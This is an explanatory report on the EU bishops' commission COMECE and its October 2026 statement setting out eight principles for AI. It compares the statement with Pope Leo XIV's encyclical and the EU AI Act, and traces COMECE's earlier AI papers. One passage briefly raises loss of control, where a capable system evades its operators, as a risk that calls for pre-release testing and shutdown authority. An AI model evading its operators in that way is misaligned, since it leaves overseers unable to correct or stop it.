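# The EU Bishops' 2026 Statement on Europe's Responsibility in the Time of Artificial Intelligence

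## The bishops' commission, the October 2026 assembly and the terms it uses

On 16 October 2026 the Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union (COMECE), which represents the Catholic bishops of the member states before the EU institutions, adopted a statement titled "Europe's responsibility in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The subtitle presents it as a call to protect the human person. The bishops ask the EU and its member states to keep AI at the service of the human person, the common good and peace. They set out eight principles for doing this, from human dignity to the rule of law, which they want Europe to apply at home and promote in international forums.

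COMECE published the text three days later. Catholic Culture's *EU bishops issue statement on Europe and AI*, a news item from an American Catholic website, gives its length as two pages. The occasion was Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, which he had published on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole church, and often the wider public. According to COMECE's press release, which the British Catholic news site ICN reprinted as *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, the bishops assign responsibility to businesses, schools, intermediary organisations and citizens as well as governments.

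### What COMECE is and what its statements are worth

In most countries the Catholic bishops meet in a standing national assembly, the bishops' conference. COMECE is the joint commission of the conferences in the EU. *Bispos da União Europeia definem 8 princípios para controlar a inteligência artificial* (2026), the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo's translation of a report by the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, dates the commission to 1980. Bishops delegated by the conferences form its plenary assembly. COMECE's president is Mariano Crociata, the Italian bishop of Latina, south of Rome. When COMECE (2026) announced a papal audience for its leadership in May, the delegation also included four vice-presidents, Antoine Hérouard, Rimantas Norvila, Nuno Brás da Silva Martins and Czeslaw Kozon, and the general secretary, Manuel Barrios Prieto, a priest.

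The delegates assemble twice a year. Between assemblies, a secretariat in Brussels follows EU legislation, and six commissions organise the work of outside experts under the bishops' guidance. COMECE's *Annual Report 2025* covers subjects including migration, agriculture and youth policy, so AI is one of many that COMECE works on. It also describes visits to Warsaw and Copenhagen, where COMECE's representatives met the governments that held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU that year.

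The Pope has a separate representative in Brussels, the apostolic nuncio to the EU. The current nuncio, Archbishop Bernardito Auza, speaks as a diplomat for the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, while COMECE speaks for the local churches. The two work closely together, and the nuncio has a standing invitation to the assembly. In the annual report, Auza describes COMECE as the church's "logical response" to the creation of the European Union, because the local churches needed a way to take part in EU decisions.

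COMECE statements are not binding on EU institutions or national governments. The European Commission usually proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopt them. The bishops have no vote at any stage, but they can try to persuade politicians and give those who already agree with them something to cite.

A COMECE statement does not bind Catholics as doctrine either. In *Apostolos suos* (1998), Pope John Paul II allowed a bishops' conference to issue authoritative teaching in its own name only if all its bishops approve the text, or if two thirds approve it and Rome then confirms it. Only the full assembly of a conference can use this power, and COMECE is a commission of delegates from many conferences. An encyclical ranks far higher because it is part of the Pope's own teaching. A Catholic is free to think that the bishops chose the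 wrong moment or emphasis, but rejecting any of the eight principles that repeats Leo XIV's teaching means disagreeing with him as well.

The churches' access to the institutions has a legal basis in Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009. Its first two paragraphs require the Union to respect the status under national law of churches and of "philosophical and non-confessional organisations", such as humanist associations. The third paragraph commits the Union to "an open, transparent and regular dialogue" with both groups. EU leaders meet religious and humanist representatives periodically, and officials meet them more often on particular subjects.

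This rather loosely worded right entitles the churches only to a conversation. The institutions do not have to consult them on any given bill, wait for their opinion or explain why they set it aside. Secular organisations nonetheless object to the churches' access. Auza, however, calls the environment in which COMECE works "deeply secularised" and the challenge immense.

### The assembly of 14 to 16 October

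The statement came at the end of COMECE's autumn assembly in Brussels, which opened with its only public session on the encyclical. The session was scheduled for the evening of 14 October at the Chapel for Europe, in the city's EU quarter. The organisers invited policymakers, civil society groups, journalists and anyone else who registered. COMECE's invitation, *Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical Magnifica humanitas to be presented in Brussels* (2026), listed two speakers, with more to come.

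One of the two was Bishop Paul Tighe, who gave the keynote. Tighe, an Irishman, is secretary of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, the department that deals with schools, universities and cultural life. In January 2025, before Leo's election, the dicastery and the Vatican's doctrinal office issued *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence.

The other was Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group. He was one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through the house, for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the revision of the EU's main AI law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. He has also co-chaired the group in which members monitor how the Commission puts that law into practice. His participation was announced, but the press accounts of the assembly do not confirm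 it. Gazeta do Povo names only Tighe, and the Slovenian Catholic weekly Družina refers to a panel of "various experts" without naming them.

COMECE held the rest of the assembly behind closed doors, apart from a Mass for Europe on the second evening, and much of the programme had little to do with AI. The bishops had invited Mairead McGuinness to discuss how to promote freedom of religion or belief. McGuinness, a former European commissioner, had recently become the EU's special envoy for that freedom outside the Union. They also planned an exchange with Jean-Baptiste de Franssu on how to finance the common good in Europe's new geopolitical situation. De Franssu is a financier who chairs the board of the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic cultural centre in Paris. Such guests are usual, and COMECE's *Strengthening Europe’s mission* (2025) had announced a European commissioner and a vice-president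 of the Parliament for the assembly a year earlier.

The assembly's theme was broader than AI. In its save-the-date notice, COMECE (2026) called the assembly "Renewing the European Project in the Light of Magnifica humanitas". The release of 19 October gives the theme as "Magnifica humanitas: Europe, Human Dignity and the Common Good". The change may be only in wording. Both versions suggest an assembly about the direction of Europe, and the bishops chose AI as the subject of their closing text. They also sent the Pope a telegram wishing him a quick recovery from lung cancer surgery, which he had undergone on the eve of the assembly.

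The fullest account of what people said on the first day is Družina's *Evropski škofje* (2026), which appeared the next morning. It draws on the presence of Anton Jamnik, the auxiliary bishop of Ljubljana and chair of COMECE's ethics commission, who presented the commission's work from the past year to the assembly. According to this account, the lectures and discussion kept returning to who human beings are and what they want to become. Participants said that AI does much good by helping people and lightening many tasks. They also saw something unpredictable in it, as a human product that seems to be growing stronger than its makers.

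Družina reports that participants considered regulation of AI necessary but thought it stood on very weak ground without ethical foundations. It does not name who made the remark, so this may not represent Tighe's position or the agreed view of the assembly. The remark is consistent with the statement the bishops adopted two days later, which set out principles rather than amendments to a law.

### The vocabulary of Catholic social teaching

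The principles use terms that have a settled meaning in Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and church documents on social, economic and political questions. Several of these terms also appear in EU law, sometimes with a narrower meaning. The everyday examples below do not come from the bishops.

**Human dignity** is the worth that every person has simply by being human. Nobody earns it through intelligence, usefulness or good behaviour, and nobody can lose it. A nurse who draws the curtain around an unconscious patient respects that patient's dignity, although the patient will never know. The church bases this dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his own image. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) also starts from this belief, and Družina reports it as a theme of the October discussions. The first article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares dignity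 inviolable without giving a reason. A humanist and a bishop can therefore support the same rule about AI for different reasons, and the statement's appeal to a secular Union depends on this.

The bishops pair dignity with human agency, which is people's ability to decide and act for themselves and stay in charge of what machines do. For example, a bank clerk keeps some agency if they can look at a customer's circumstances and overrule the software's refusal of a loan, but not if they may only read the refusal aloud.

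The **common good** means the social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. It differs from the greatest total benefit. If a town improves the drinking water supply for nine districts and cuts off the tenth, the average household may be better off, but the town has damaged the common good because some residents no longer share in a condition that everyone needs. The difference is important for technology policy because an AI system can likewise work well on average but badly for one group.

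**Solidarity** is the duty of people and groups to take responsibility for one another. In his encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987), John Paul II described it as a firm commitment to the good of all, rather than a vague feeling of compassion. In health insurance, for example, healthy workers pay contributions that cover the treatment of sick colleagues, including some they will never meet.

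**Subsidiarity** is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well. Pius XI gave it its classic form in *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), where he called it an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do themselves. For example, teachers and parents can plan a school trip themselves, and the education ministry should handle only what no single school could, such as national safety rules. The principle also requires the higher body to help when the lower one cannot cope, which its users sometimes forget. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union includes a version of subsidiarity. Outside its exclusive areas, the Union may act only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves. The treaty rule concerns the relation between the Union and the member states, including their regions and municipalities. The Catholic principle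 also covers families, parishes, trade unions and associations.

**Care for creation** is the duty to protect the natural world, which Christians believe God made and entrusted to human beings. Pope Francis developed the idea most fully in *Laudato si'* (2015), where he linked damage to the environment with harm to the poor. A family practises it on a small scale by repairing a washing machine instead of replacing it. In AI, it applies most obviously to the electricity and water that data centres use.

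These terms can conflict. Solidarity tends to favour pooling money and capacity at a high level, because a wider pool can carry heavier burdens, while subsidiarity favours leaving control close to the people affected. A health system can do both, with national funding and local doctors who decide on treatment, but someone has to decide which responsibilities belong at each level. The bishops combine the common good, solidarity, subsidiarity, care for creation and justice in a single principle, and whoever applies it to a specific project will have to decide how much weight to give each.

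### The AI Act in outline

*EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* (Camara, 2026) reported in June that the EU had said the encyclical echoed values in its own technology laws. At the time, the Parliament was moving to ease parts of the most important of those laws.

That law is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which bases the duties of companies and public bodies mainly on the risk that a use of AI creates. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical and safety purposes, software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices. Many systems for sorting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who receives public benefits are classed as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and the organisations that use them also have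 duties. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and to deepfakes, which must be labelled. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training material, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act does not cover AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

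## What the statement says and what it takes from Pope Leo's encyclical

The bishops' commission, COMECE, based the title and subtitle of its statement on the subtitle of Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", dividing the phrase between them. According to *EU-Bischofskommission* (2026), a report by the German Catholic news agency KNA, the bishops also refer to the encyclical when they make their demands.

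The points below come from COMECE's press release, which summarizes the two-page statement. The release lists the eight principles without any explanation the bishops may have given for them, and the full text may also cover subjects that the release omits.

### From AI's opportunities to the call for leadership

The summary begins with the "significant opportunities" the bishops see in AI for the common good and for integral human development, a Catholic term for the growth of the whole person and of every person. Paul VI gave the idea its standard form in *Populorum progressio* (1967), where he argued that economic growth alone is not development. Leo is at least as positive about technology as the bishops are. In paragraph 4 of his encyclical, he rejects the view that technology is hostile to humanity and credits it with greatly improving living conditions over the centuries. In paragraph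 9, he calls scientific discoveries talents that human beings have received so that they may bear fruit.

The bishops also think that the rapid development of AI raises "profound anthropological, ethical, social and legal questions". One ethical and legal question is whether an employer may use software to rank job applicants. In church documents, anthropological questions are about what a human being is, for example whether a program that writes a letter of condolence does the same thing as the friend who would otherwise have written it.

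The Holy See had discussed such questions at length in *Antiqua et nova*, its note of January 2025. *Antiqua et nova* first distinguishes what "intelligence" means in computing from what it means in a human being, then sets out a Christian account of the human mind, and finally gives guidelines for using AI. It concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not count as an artificial form of it. A program may complete tasks that require intelligence in a person, but on this account understanding also involves a body, relationships and a search for truth. Many computer scientists define intelligence by performance and would not accept the distinction, but they could still accept one of the note's practical conclusions, that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

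The bishops say that humanity stands at "a decisive moment" and that a renewed commitment to "the dignity of every person, justice and fraternity" must guide technological progress. This is very close to paragraph 1 of the encyclical, where Leo writes of a "pivotal choice" and names dignity, justice and fraternity in the same order. For Leo, however, the choice is between a new Tower of Babel and a city in which God and humanity live together.

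The bishops recognise the EU's efforts to regulate AI and encourage it to lead in this field in line with its founding values. COMECE (2024) had already welcomed the AI Act. KNA reports that the bishops also want the EU to give priority to human dignity in its legislation. In paragraph 5 of the encyclical, Leo also calls for "adequate regulatory tools" to uphold justice and curb the distorting effects of technological power. He adds that regulation is not the whole issue, because one must also ask who holds this power and how they use it. That concern is harder to turn into a request to the EU, which can oblige a company to test a product but has less influence over who comes to own the chips, data and models. Its main means of influencing ownership, such as merger control and public investment, lie outside the AI Act.

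The bishops call on Europe to act "with urgency, ambition and responsibility". Leo is more wary of haste, warning in paragraph 6 that people who attend only to immediate events may let a succession of emergencies set their direction. The two positions are compatible if Europe moves quickly on matters it has already thought through, but the release contains no ranking of what is urgent.

The bishops think Europe should use this urgency to strengthen its digital capacities and take part in AI research, design and development. They also want the EU to play a leading part in international cooperation to ensure respect for human rights, prevent harmful uses and make access to the benefits fair. This role for Europe is their clearest addition to the encyclical's introduction, in which Leo addresses all people of goodwill and gives no region its own task.

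In an address of 21 August, Leo warned of new forms of technological dependence, with poorer nations relying more and more on wealthier ones (Vatican, 2026). He feared that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", and he cited numbers 178 and 179, evidently paragraphs of the encyclical. His concern there is for poorer nations, whereas the bishops are asking a rich region to build up its own capacity. If a European firm replaced an American one as the supplier of closed AI services to a Kenyan ministry, Europe would become less dependent on others, but Kenya would be as dependent as before. The bishops' demand for fair access addresses this problem, but only if the EU gives it some weight when it funds its own industry.

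Just before the principles, the statement lists those who share the responsibility: European institutions, businesses, intermediary organisations, educational communities and citizens. Intermediary organisations are bodies between the individual and the state, such as trade unions, charities and professional associations. Leo's list in paragraph 13 is longer and includes scientists, workers, legislators, popular movements and faith communities.

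Sharing a responsibility among everyone can easily leave nobody accountable for it. Leo's model for sharing responsibility is the biblical story of Nehemiah, who organised the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls after the Babylonian exile. Nehemiah gave each family its own section, so anyone walking past could see whose section was unfinished. The release does not divide the work in a comparable way among the groups that the bishops name, so the EU would have to do so.

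### Leo's argument about technology and power

Leo XIV published the encyclical 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and capital, which began modern Catholic social teaching. Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because of that letter, and that AI was another industrial revolution. In paragraph 17 he writes that AI challenges the categories of Catholic social teaching "from within" and that they need to develop, which makes AI more than another theme for the teaching to study. The bishops' principles, as listed, use the inherited categories unchanged.

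Leo organises his introduction around two biblical images, Nehemiah's wall and Babel, where people with a single language and a single technology tried to build a tower to heaven. In paragraph 10 he describes a "Babel syndrome" in which people idolise profit at the expense of the weak, impose a uniformity that cancels differences, and pretend that one language, even a digital one, can translate everything about a person into data and performance. Nehemiah, by contrast, inspected the ruins before he acted and did not impose solutions from above. The contrast has limits as policy advice, since some problems need a single standard, such as a shared file format that lets hospitals exchange records. Leo objects to uniformity that leaves no room for people's differences, which a shared file format hardly creates.

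Leo also writes in the introduction (paragraph 9) that technology is not evil in itself but is "never neutral" in practice, because it takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This claim has more direct consequences for law, since it implies that punishing misuse is not enough. A program trained on a firm's past hiring decisions to sort applications may reject good candidates even when the personnel officer uses it as the manual recommends. To prevent this, the law also has to apply to the people who designed and trained the program. By including those who regulate technology, Leo also makes legislators partly responsible for what it becomes.

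The encyclical's third chapter opens with a section on "the technocratic paradigm and digital power". Pope Francis had made the term "technocratic paradigm" prominent in *Laudato si'*. He meant the habit of treating nature and one another as material to master, and of assuming that whatever increases technical and economic power must be good. Managers of a care home have fallen into this habit if they judge nurses only by minutes per resident because minutes are what the software can count. Even if the software is accurate, they are mistaking the part of the work it can measure for the whole. Leo quotes *Laudato si'* twice on technological power, in paragraphs 4 and 5, so the idea appears well before the section named after it.

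In paragraph 5, he applies this idea to the present, writing that it was once largely up to the state to guide innovation, but that today the main drivers are private and often transnational parties with more resources than many governments. *Pope warns against risk of dehumanisation linked to AI*, an article in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, quotes a related passage in which Leo observes that control over platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power often lies with "major economic and technological players" instead of states. He also warns against power "in the hands of a few".

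The historical claim fits nuclear energy and spaceflight better than the telephone or the car, which private firms largely developed. Leo also complains both that too few people hold the power and that those who hold it do not answer to the public, and these problems call for different remedies. A competition authority could split a dominant AI company into five, but the owners of all five could still answer mainly to investors. A government could nationalise the company and answer to voters, but that would concentrate power even further, and a state can use AI to watch its citizens. The encyclical's fourth chapter includes a section on "dependencies and societal control", so Leo's concern extends beyond ownership.

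In the third chapter, Leo discusses AI under two headings. He first calls it "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", then turns to responsibility, transparency and governance. Some of the practices he has in mind already appear in paragraph 14, including responsible planning, assessing human and social impact, including the most vulnerable people and teaching digital literacy. The impact assessment is the easiest to compare with EU law, because the AI Act already requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

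The chapter also criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his early work, hold that people should be free to use technology to slow ageing, sharpen thought and overcome other biological limits. Posthumanism is a looser label for views on which human beings have no special place in the world or will give way to successors. Leo lays the groundwork for his answer in paragraph 12, where he says that people should accept human limits and weakness without treating them as "an error to be corrected", and should distrust the hope of unlimited "upgrades". He argues that fulfilment comes from a growth in which freedom and responsibility go with mutual care, and that it is unfair for some people to pursue unlimited self-assertion while many lack basic necessities.

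Transhumanists commonly reply that medicine has always treated weaknesses as errors to correct. Cochlear implants let many deaf people hear, and few would tell a patient to accept deafness as a limit. Leo himself lists healing among the powers of technology, so he cannot be objecting to every correction of weakness. Most plausibly, he objects to the promise of freedom from all weakness. His argument from fairness would lose force if an enhancement became as cheap as a vaccine, but his argument about fulfilment would still apply. A secular legislature would find the fulfilment argument harder to use, however, because Leo locates the authentic "more than human" in God's grace.

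### The eight principles and their counterparts in the encyclical

The table follows COMECE's wording of the principles closely. The release contains no paragraph references, so the right-hand column matches each principle to the encyclical by subject.

| | Principle | Form | Closest passages in *Magnifica humanitas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity and human agency must remain paramount | Goal | 1, 12, 15 and 16; chapter two on equal dignity |
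| 2 | The common good, solidarity, subsidiarity, care for creation and justice must guide innovation | Goal | 13 and 14; chapter two on the principles of social teaching |
| 3 | Responsibility, transparency and accountability must accompany AI | Goal, close to a duty | 5, 13 and 14; chapter three on responsibility, transparency and governance |
| 4 | AI must not become a source of discrimination, exclusion or manipulation | Prohibition | 9, 10 and 14; also 95, 150 and 171 |
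| 5 | AI must not diminish or displace human uniqueness, nor may people become data or commodities | Prohibition | 10, 12 and 15; chapter three on transhumanism |
| 6 | The digital and technological commons require responsible governance | Goal | 5 and 14; also 178 and 179 |
| 7 | Democracy and the rule of law must be protected | Goal | 5; chapter four on truth and democracy |
| 8 | AI must contribute to peace and human fraternity | Goal | 1, 9 and 14; chapter five |

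The opening principle is that Europe should put human dignity and human agency, meaning people's power to decide, ahead of other aims such as speed or cost. Dignity is a theme throughout the encyclical. Leo writes in paragraph 15 that new forms of dehumanisation threaten it, and in paragraph 16 that the human person should be at the centre of people's choices. "Human agency" is more typical of EU policy language. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements, which also included transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and environmental well-being. The bishops therefore express much of Leo's teaching in words that EU officials have used for years. This makes the text easier for officials to accept, but also easier for them to say that they already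 comply.

The bishops ask Europe to judge new technology by the common good, subsidiarity, solidarity, social justice and care for creation. These principles raise the questions of whether everyone shares in the technology's benefits, who decides about it and how it affects the natural world. The first four appear in the second chapter of the encyclical, along with the universal destination of goods, which the bishops replace with care for creation. The universal destination of goods means that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone, so private property is legitimate but carries obligations to people who have none. Leo names it again in paragraph 14 among his standards for judging technology, together with the "preferential option for the poor", the rule that the needs of the poorest come first.

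Neither phrase is in the list of eight. Both are awkward to put to a legislature, and the universal destination of goods bears on who should own data and computing power. The bishops ask elsewhere for fair access to the benefits of AI, which expresses part of the same idea more mildly. They may also use the two phrases in the full text.

In paragraph 13, Leo uses "subsidiarity" in a slightly unusual sense, to mean cooperation between generations, peoples, disciplines and cultures in which everyone has a part. A national government could cite the subsidiarity rule in the EU treaties against Brussels to keep control of AI in its schools, but paragraph 13 gives little support for keeping teachers and parents out of the decision.

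In calling for responsibility, transparency and accountability, the bishops ask that someone answer for what an AI system does, and that others be able to find out who that person is and how the system works. They follow the heading in Leo's third chapter but use "accountability" where he uses "governance". This small change probably helps, because a company can have an elaborate governance structure in which nobody has to explain a wrong decision to the person it harmed.

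Discrimination, exclusion and manipulation are separate wrongs, although one system may involve all three. A lending program discriminates if it gives worse terms to people of one ethnic origin without good reason. A town excludes people if it accepts applications for a parking permit only through an app that some elderly residents cannot use. A shopping assistant manipulates a customer if it exploits loneliness to sell a subscription. Leo writes in paragraph 9 that technology can "divide, exclude and generate new forms of injustice". In the August address that the Vatican published, he complained that algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible, that platforms shape public discourse without accountability and that optimising systems comes before workers' dignity. He cited numbers 95, 150 and 171 for these points together.

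The principle on human uniqueness is the most philosophical of the eight, and its wording is puzzling. If, as the church teaches, God gives every person a unique worth that nobody can lose, no machine could diminish it. The bishops presumably mean that people may stop recognising that worth, for instance when they treat a chatbot as a full substitute for a friend. A legislator would struggle to write a test for this. The second half of the principle, on data and commodities, is more practical and stays close to Leo's warning in paragraph 10 against translating the person into data and performance. An insurer needs data about a client, but it reduces the client to that data only when the file is all that counts and the client can add nothing to it.

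In the principle on the commons, the bishops ask Europe to look after digital resources held or governed for shared use, such as open software and public supercomputers. This is the nearest the list comes to Leo's concern about who controls platforms, data and computing power, but the bishops have softened it, at least in this wording. Leo identifies concentrated private power as a problem, while this principle is about caring for shared resources and does not mention the companies that own most of the rest. The release includes the companies among those who share responsibility. Leo also counts entrepreneurs among the builders in paragraph 13, so the bishops' invitation to business does not depart from him. Near the end, the bishops also insist that economic interests alone must not determine the future of AI.

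Democracy and the rule of law are among the founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, and including them makes the list more European than the encyclical's introduction. Leo connects democracy to truth, which he treats as a common good in the fourth chapter, because citizens who cannot agree on what happened can hardly decide together what to do about it. The bishops' sentence would cover forged videos before an election, as well as a government that lets software issue penalties that nobody can appeal. The bishops do not specify in the release who threatens democracy or who should protect it.

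The closing principle is that AI should contribute to peace and human fraternity, so a system that merely does no harm would not satisfy it. In paragraph 14 of the encyclical, Leo lists peace among his standards for judging technology, and he devotes the fifth chapter to war, weapons and diplomacy.

Apart from "care for creation", none of the eight principles contains a religious term, whereas Leo writes in paragraph 11 that building for the common good means first of all building on "a firm relationship with God". The encyclical does give some support for the bishops' secular wording. In paragraph 18, Leo acknowledges that people may see Catholic social teaching as undue interference or an ethical code "imposed from above", and he answers that the church recognises the distinction between the religious and the political community. Listing principles that a humanist could accept is one way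 to respect that distinction, although the list omits the bishops' religious reasons for holding them.

### Goals and prohibitions

Most of the principles state a goal, such as technology guided by the common good, but those on discrimination and human uniqueness forbid an outcome. This difference should matter to lawmakers, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a national employment service wants software to choose which jobseekers get a place on a training course. In a trial, the share of all jobseekers who find work within a year rises from 40 to 46 per cent. Among those over 55, it falls from 30 to 24 per cent because the software sends fewer of them on courses.

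A minister guided only by the common good has a wide choice. The better average does not excuse abandoning the older group, because the common good in the Catholic sense must reach everyone. But the minister could still approve the software, fund separate courses for older people and review the figures in two years. A rival politician equally committed to the common good could prefer to delay the software. A 58-year-old who has lost a place could complain to a member of parliament, but could not ask a court to rule that the ministry had not been guided by the common good.

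A ban on discrimination narrows the inquiry to whether the software disadvantages people because of their age without sufficient reason. If it does, the service must change it or switch it off, even though the average has improved. The 58-year-old can now bring a claim, and a judge can decide it.

A court may still have to weigh interests when discrimination is prohibited. The EU's employment equality directive of 2000, which covers vocational training, lets an organisation justify some differences in treatment by age if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The service could argue that it was giving the courses to people who would benefit longest. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the directive requires the service, which chose the software, to prove to the court that it did not discriminate unlawfully.

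However, a lawmaker could not work with prohibitions alone. Europe would satisfy both of the bishops' prohibitions if it used no AI at all, but the bishops do not want that, since they call for more European research and development. Their goals give Europe a reason to build AI within the limits set by the prohibitions. The principle on accountability is easier to turn into enforceable duties than the other goals. A law can require an organisation to keep records of a system's decisions, name the person in charge and give reasons to anyone affected. A legislator would first need to define manipulation and exclusion, because ordinary advertising also tries to influence people and every entrance examination excludes someone.

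### Enforcement and loss of control

In its release, COMECE mentions existing regulation but does not name the AI Act, set a deadline or budget, or say which body should enforce the principles. The full text may be more specific. If not, the omission would be understandable in a two-page statement addressed to the Union and 27 governments, which have different powers over courts, schools and armies. But officials could then endorse all eight principles without committing to any particular action, and nobody could later show that they had failed.

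The release also does not mention loss of control over advanced AI, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop a very capable system. On an ordinary reading, the requirement that human agency remain paramount would cover this, but it also covers the much more common case of an official who approves whatever the software recommends. The two problems need different remedies. The official may need more time and the authority to disagree, while a system that evades its operators calls for technical tests before it is released and someone with the power to order a shutdown.

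The Vatican referred to existential risk when discussing autonomous weapons in *Antiqua et nova*, and Leo writes in paragraph 4 that new technologies lead in directions people cannot yet fully predict. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more specific than the bishops' list. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of losing control, along with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help in making weapons of mass destruction. They must also set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable.

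## What the bishops asked of EU AI law before the statement, and what they got

COMECE's earlier papers on AI made more specific requests than the eight principles do. The main papers date from 2019, 2020 and 2024, and EU lawmakers have since legislated on many of the same subjects. A law that matches a request does not prove that COMECE influenced it, because other organisations often wanted the same thing.

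### The 2019 paper on robots

In February 2019 COMECE published *Robotisation of Life*, a short paper on the ethics of robots. According to COMECE, a working group led by the moral theologian Antonio Autiero wrote it with help from experts in philosophy, law and engineering. The group defined a robot as a system with a sensor, a processor and an effector, the part that acts on the surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, uses these parts to detect a chair leg, compute a way round it and turn its wheels.

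The group's main worry was that people gain power over their surroundings by handing tasks to machines, but lose some of their own control with each task they hand over. It argued that a machine acts only according to its original programming, so ultimate responsibility always lies with human beings. That description fits a factory robot of 2019 better than a current language model, which developers train rather than program line by line and whose answers they cannot fully predict. The conclusion about responsibility can still hold, because a legislature can make a company answer for product behaviour the company did not foresee.

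The paper contains few requests that lawmakers could act on directly. The group wanted legislators to keep the labour market secure and protect workers' rights, and it warned that robots could take over the simple jobs where young and unskilled people start out. The AI Act's duties for hiring and management software do not address the loss of entry-level jobs. The group also rejected legal personality for robots and considered the existing liability rules adequate.

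### The 2020 response to the Commission's white paper

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on artificial intelligence, setting out options before it proposed legislation, and asked the public to comment. COMECE's *Annex to the public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and the questionnaire submitted with it are the most detailed of the bishops' papers. The Commission had suggested strict duties only for risky applications in risky sectors. COMECE objected that a dangerous application could escape these duties if its sector was not considered risky. It wanted each application assessed separately on a four-level risk scale, an idea it took from Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

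| What COMECE asked for in 2020 | What EU law has done since |
|---|---|
| Judge risk by application instead of sector | Largely the same approach: the AI Act lists high-risk uses and bans a few others, but does not require a separate examination of every application |
| Have outside bodies assess high-risk services before and after release | Mostly no: makers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves before release, and public authorities can investigate afterwards |
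| Set up national supervisors but no new EU agency | Yes in form: each member state names its supervisors, and the new AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Name the churches among those to be consulted | No: the article on the Act's advisory forum names industry, civil society and academia, among others, but not churches |
| Consider counting software as a product in liability law | Yes, in the Product Liability Directive of 2024 |
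| Reverse the burden of proof in some cases | In part: courts may presume a defect in certain circumstances |
| Include strong clauses on children | In part: the Act bans AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, and makers of high-risk systems must consider the effects on minors |
| Avoid words such as "autonomy" for AI | No: the Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" |

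EU law matches the bishops' requests most closely on liability. Under the old directive of 1985, lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. If a care robot dropped a patient because of faulty software that its manufacturer had bought from another firm, the patient might have had no claim against the software firm. The new directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

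The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if the firm withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the software was defective. It can also presume this if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The firm may rebut the presumption, so the rule is weaker than a full reversal of the burden of proof. COMECE had suggested linking any reversal to transparency duties, and the rule on withheld evidence works similarly. The Commission had already raised the status of software and the burden of proof in a report published with the white paper, though, so COMECE was supporting ideas under discussion.

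Lawmakers went further on facial recognition than the bishops had asked in their written answers. COMECE asked for strict application of data protection law and more EU guidance. The AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few listed purposes, such as searching for a missing person.

COMECE was also concerned about specific uses of AI, most of all in democratic processes and the courts, in robots that patrol borders, and in care robots. The AI Act's high-risk list includes certain uses in elections, justice and border control. It has no category for care robots, although some may count as high-risk under product safety rules. COMECE wanted everyone in a robot's care to be able to see that it was in use, predict what it would do and stop it. It also raised the issue of how much energy server farms consume. The Act now requires developers of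 general-purpose models to document how much energy a model uses, but it sets no limit.

Some requests concerned the church's own position. COMECE was disappointed that the white paper did not mention churches as partners in consultation, and it feared that using AI against money laundering could lead to undue interference in how churches and charities organise themselves. That fear may be reasonable, since a program that looks for unusual payments could flag a parish collecting cash for a mission abroad. But here the bishops were representing organisations that would have to comply.

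### The 2024 statement, existential risk and a treaty

COMECE's ethics commission, under Anton Jamnik, wrote *A European Call for Responsibility*, dated 27 January 2024. COMECE released it on 2 February, the day the member states' ambassadors endorsed the final compromise on the AI Act. Negotiators had settled the main points in December, so the statement could only affect how the EU applied the Act and what it did next.

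The ethics commission had already asked for much of what is on the 2026 list. It called for the protection of human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity, solidarity, justice, democracy and the rule of law, and insisted that AI should never be a source of discriminatory decisions. It also wanted risk assessment and technical documentation, which the agreed text of the Act already required for high-risk systems. COMECE's summary of the 2026 statement adds the digital commons, peace and fraternity to the principles and omits the demand for documentation.

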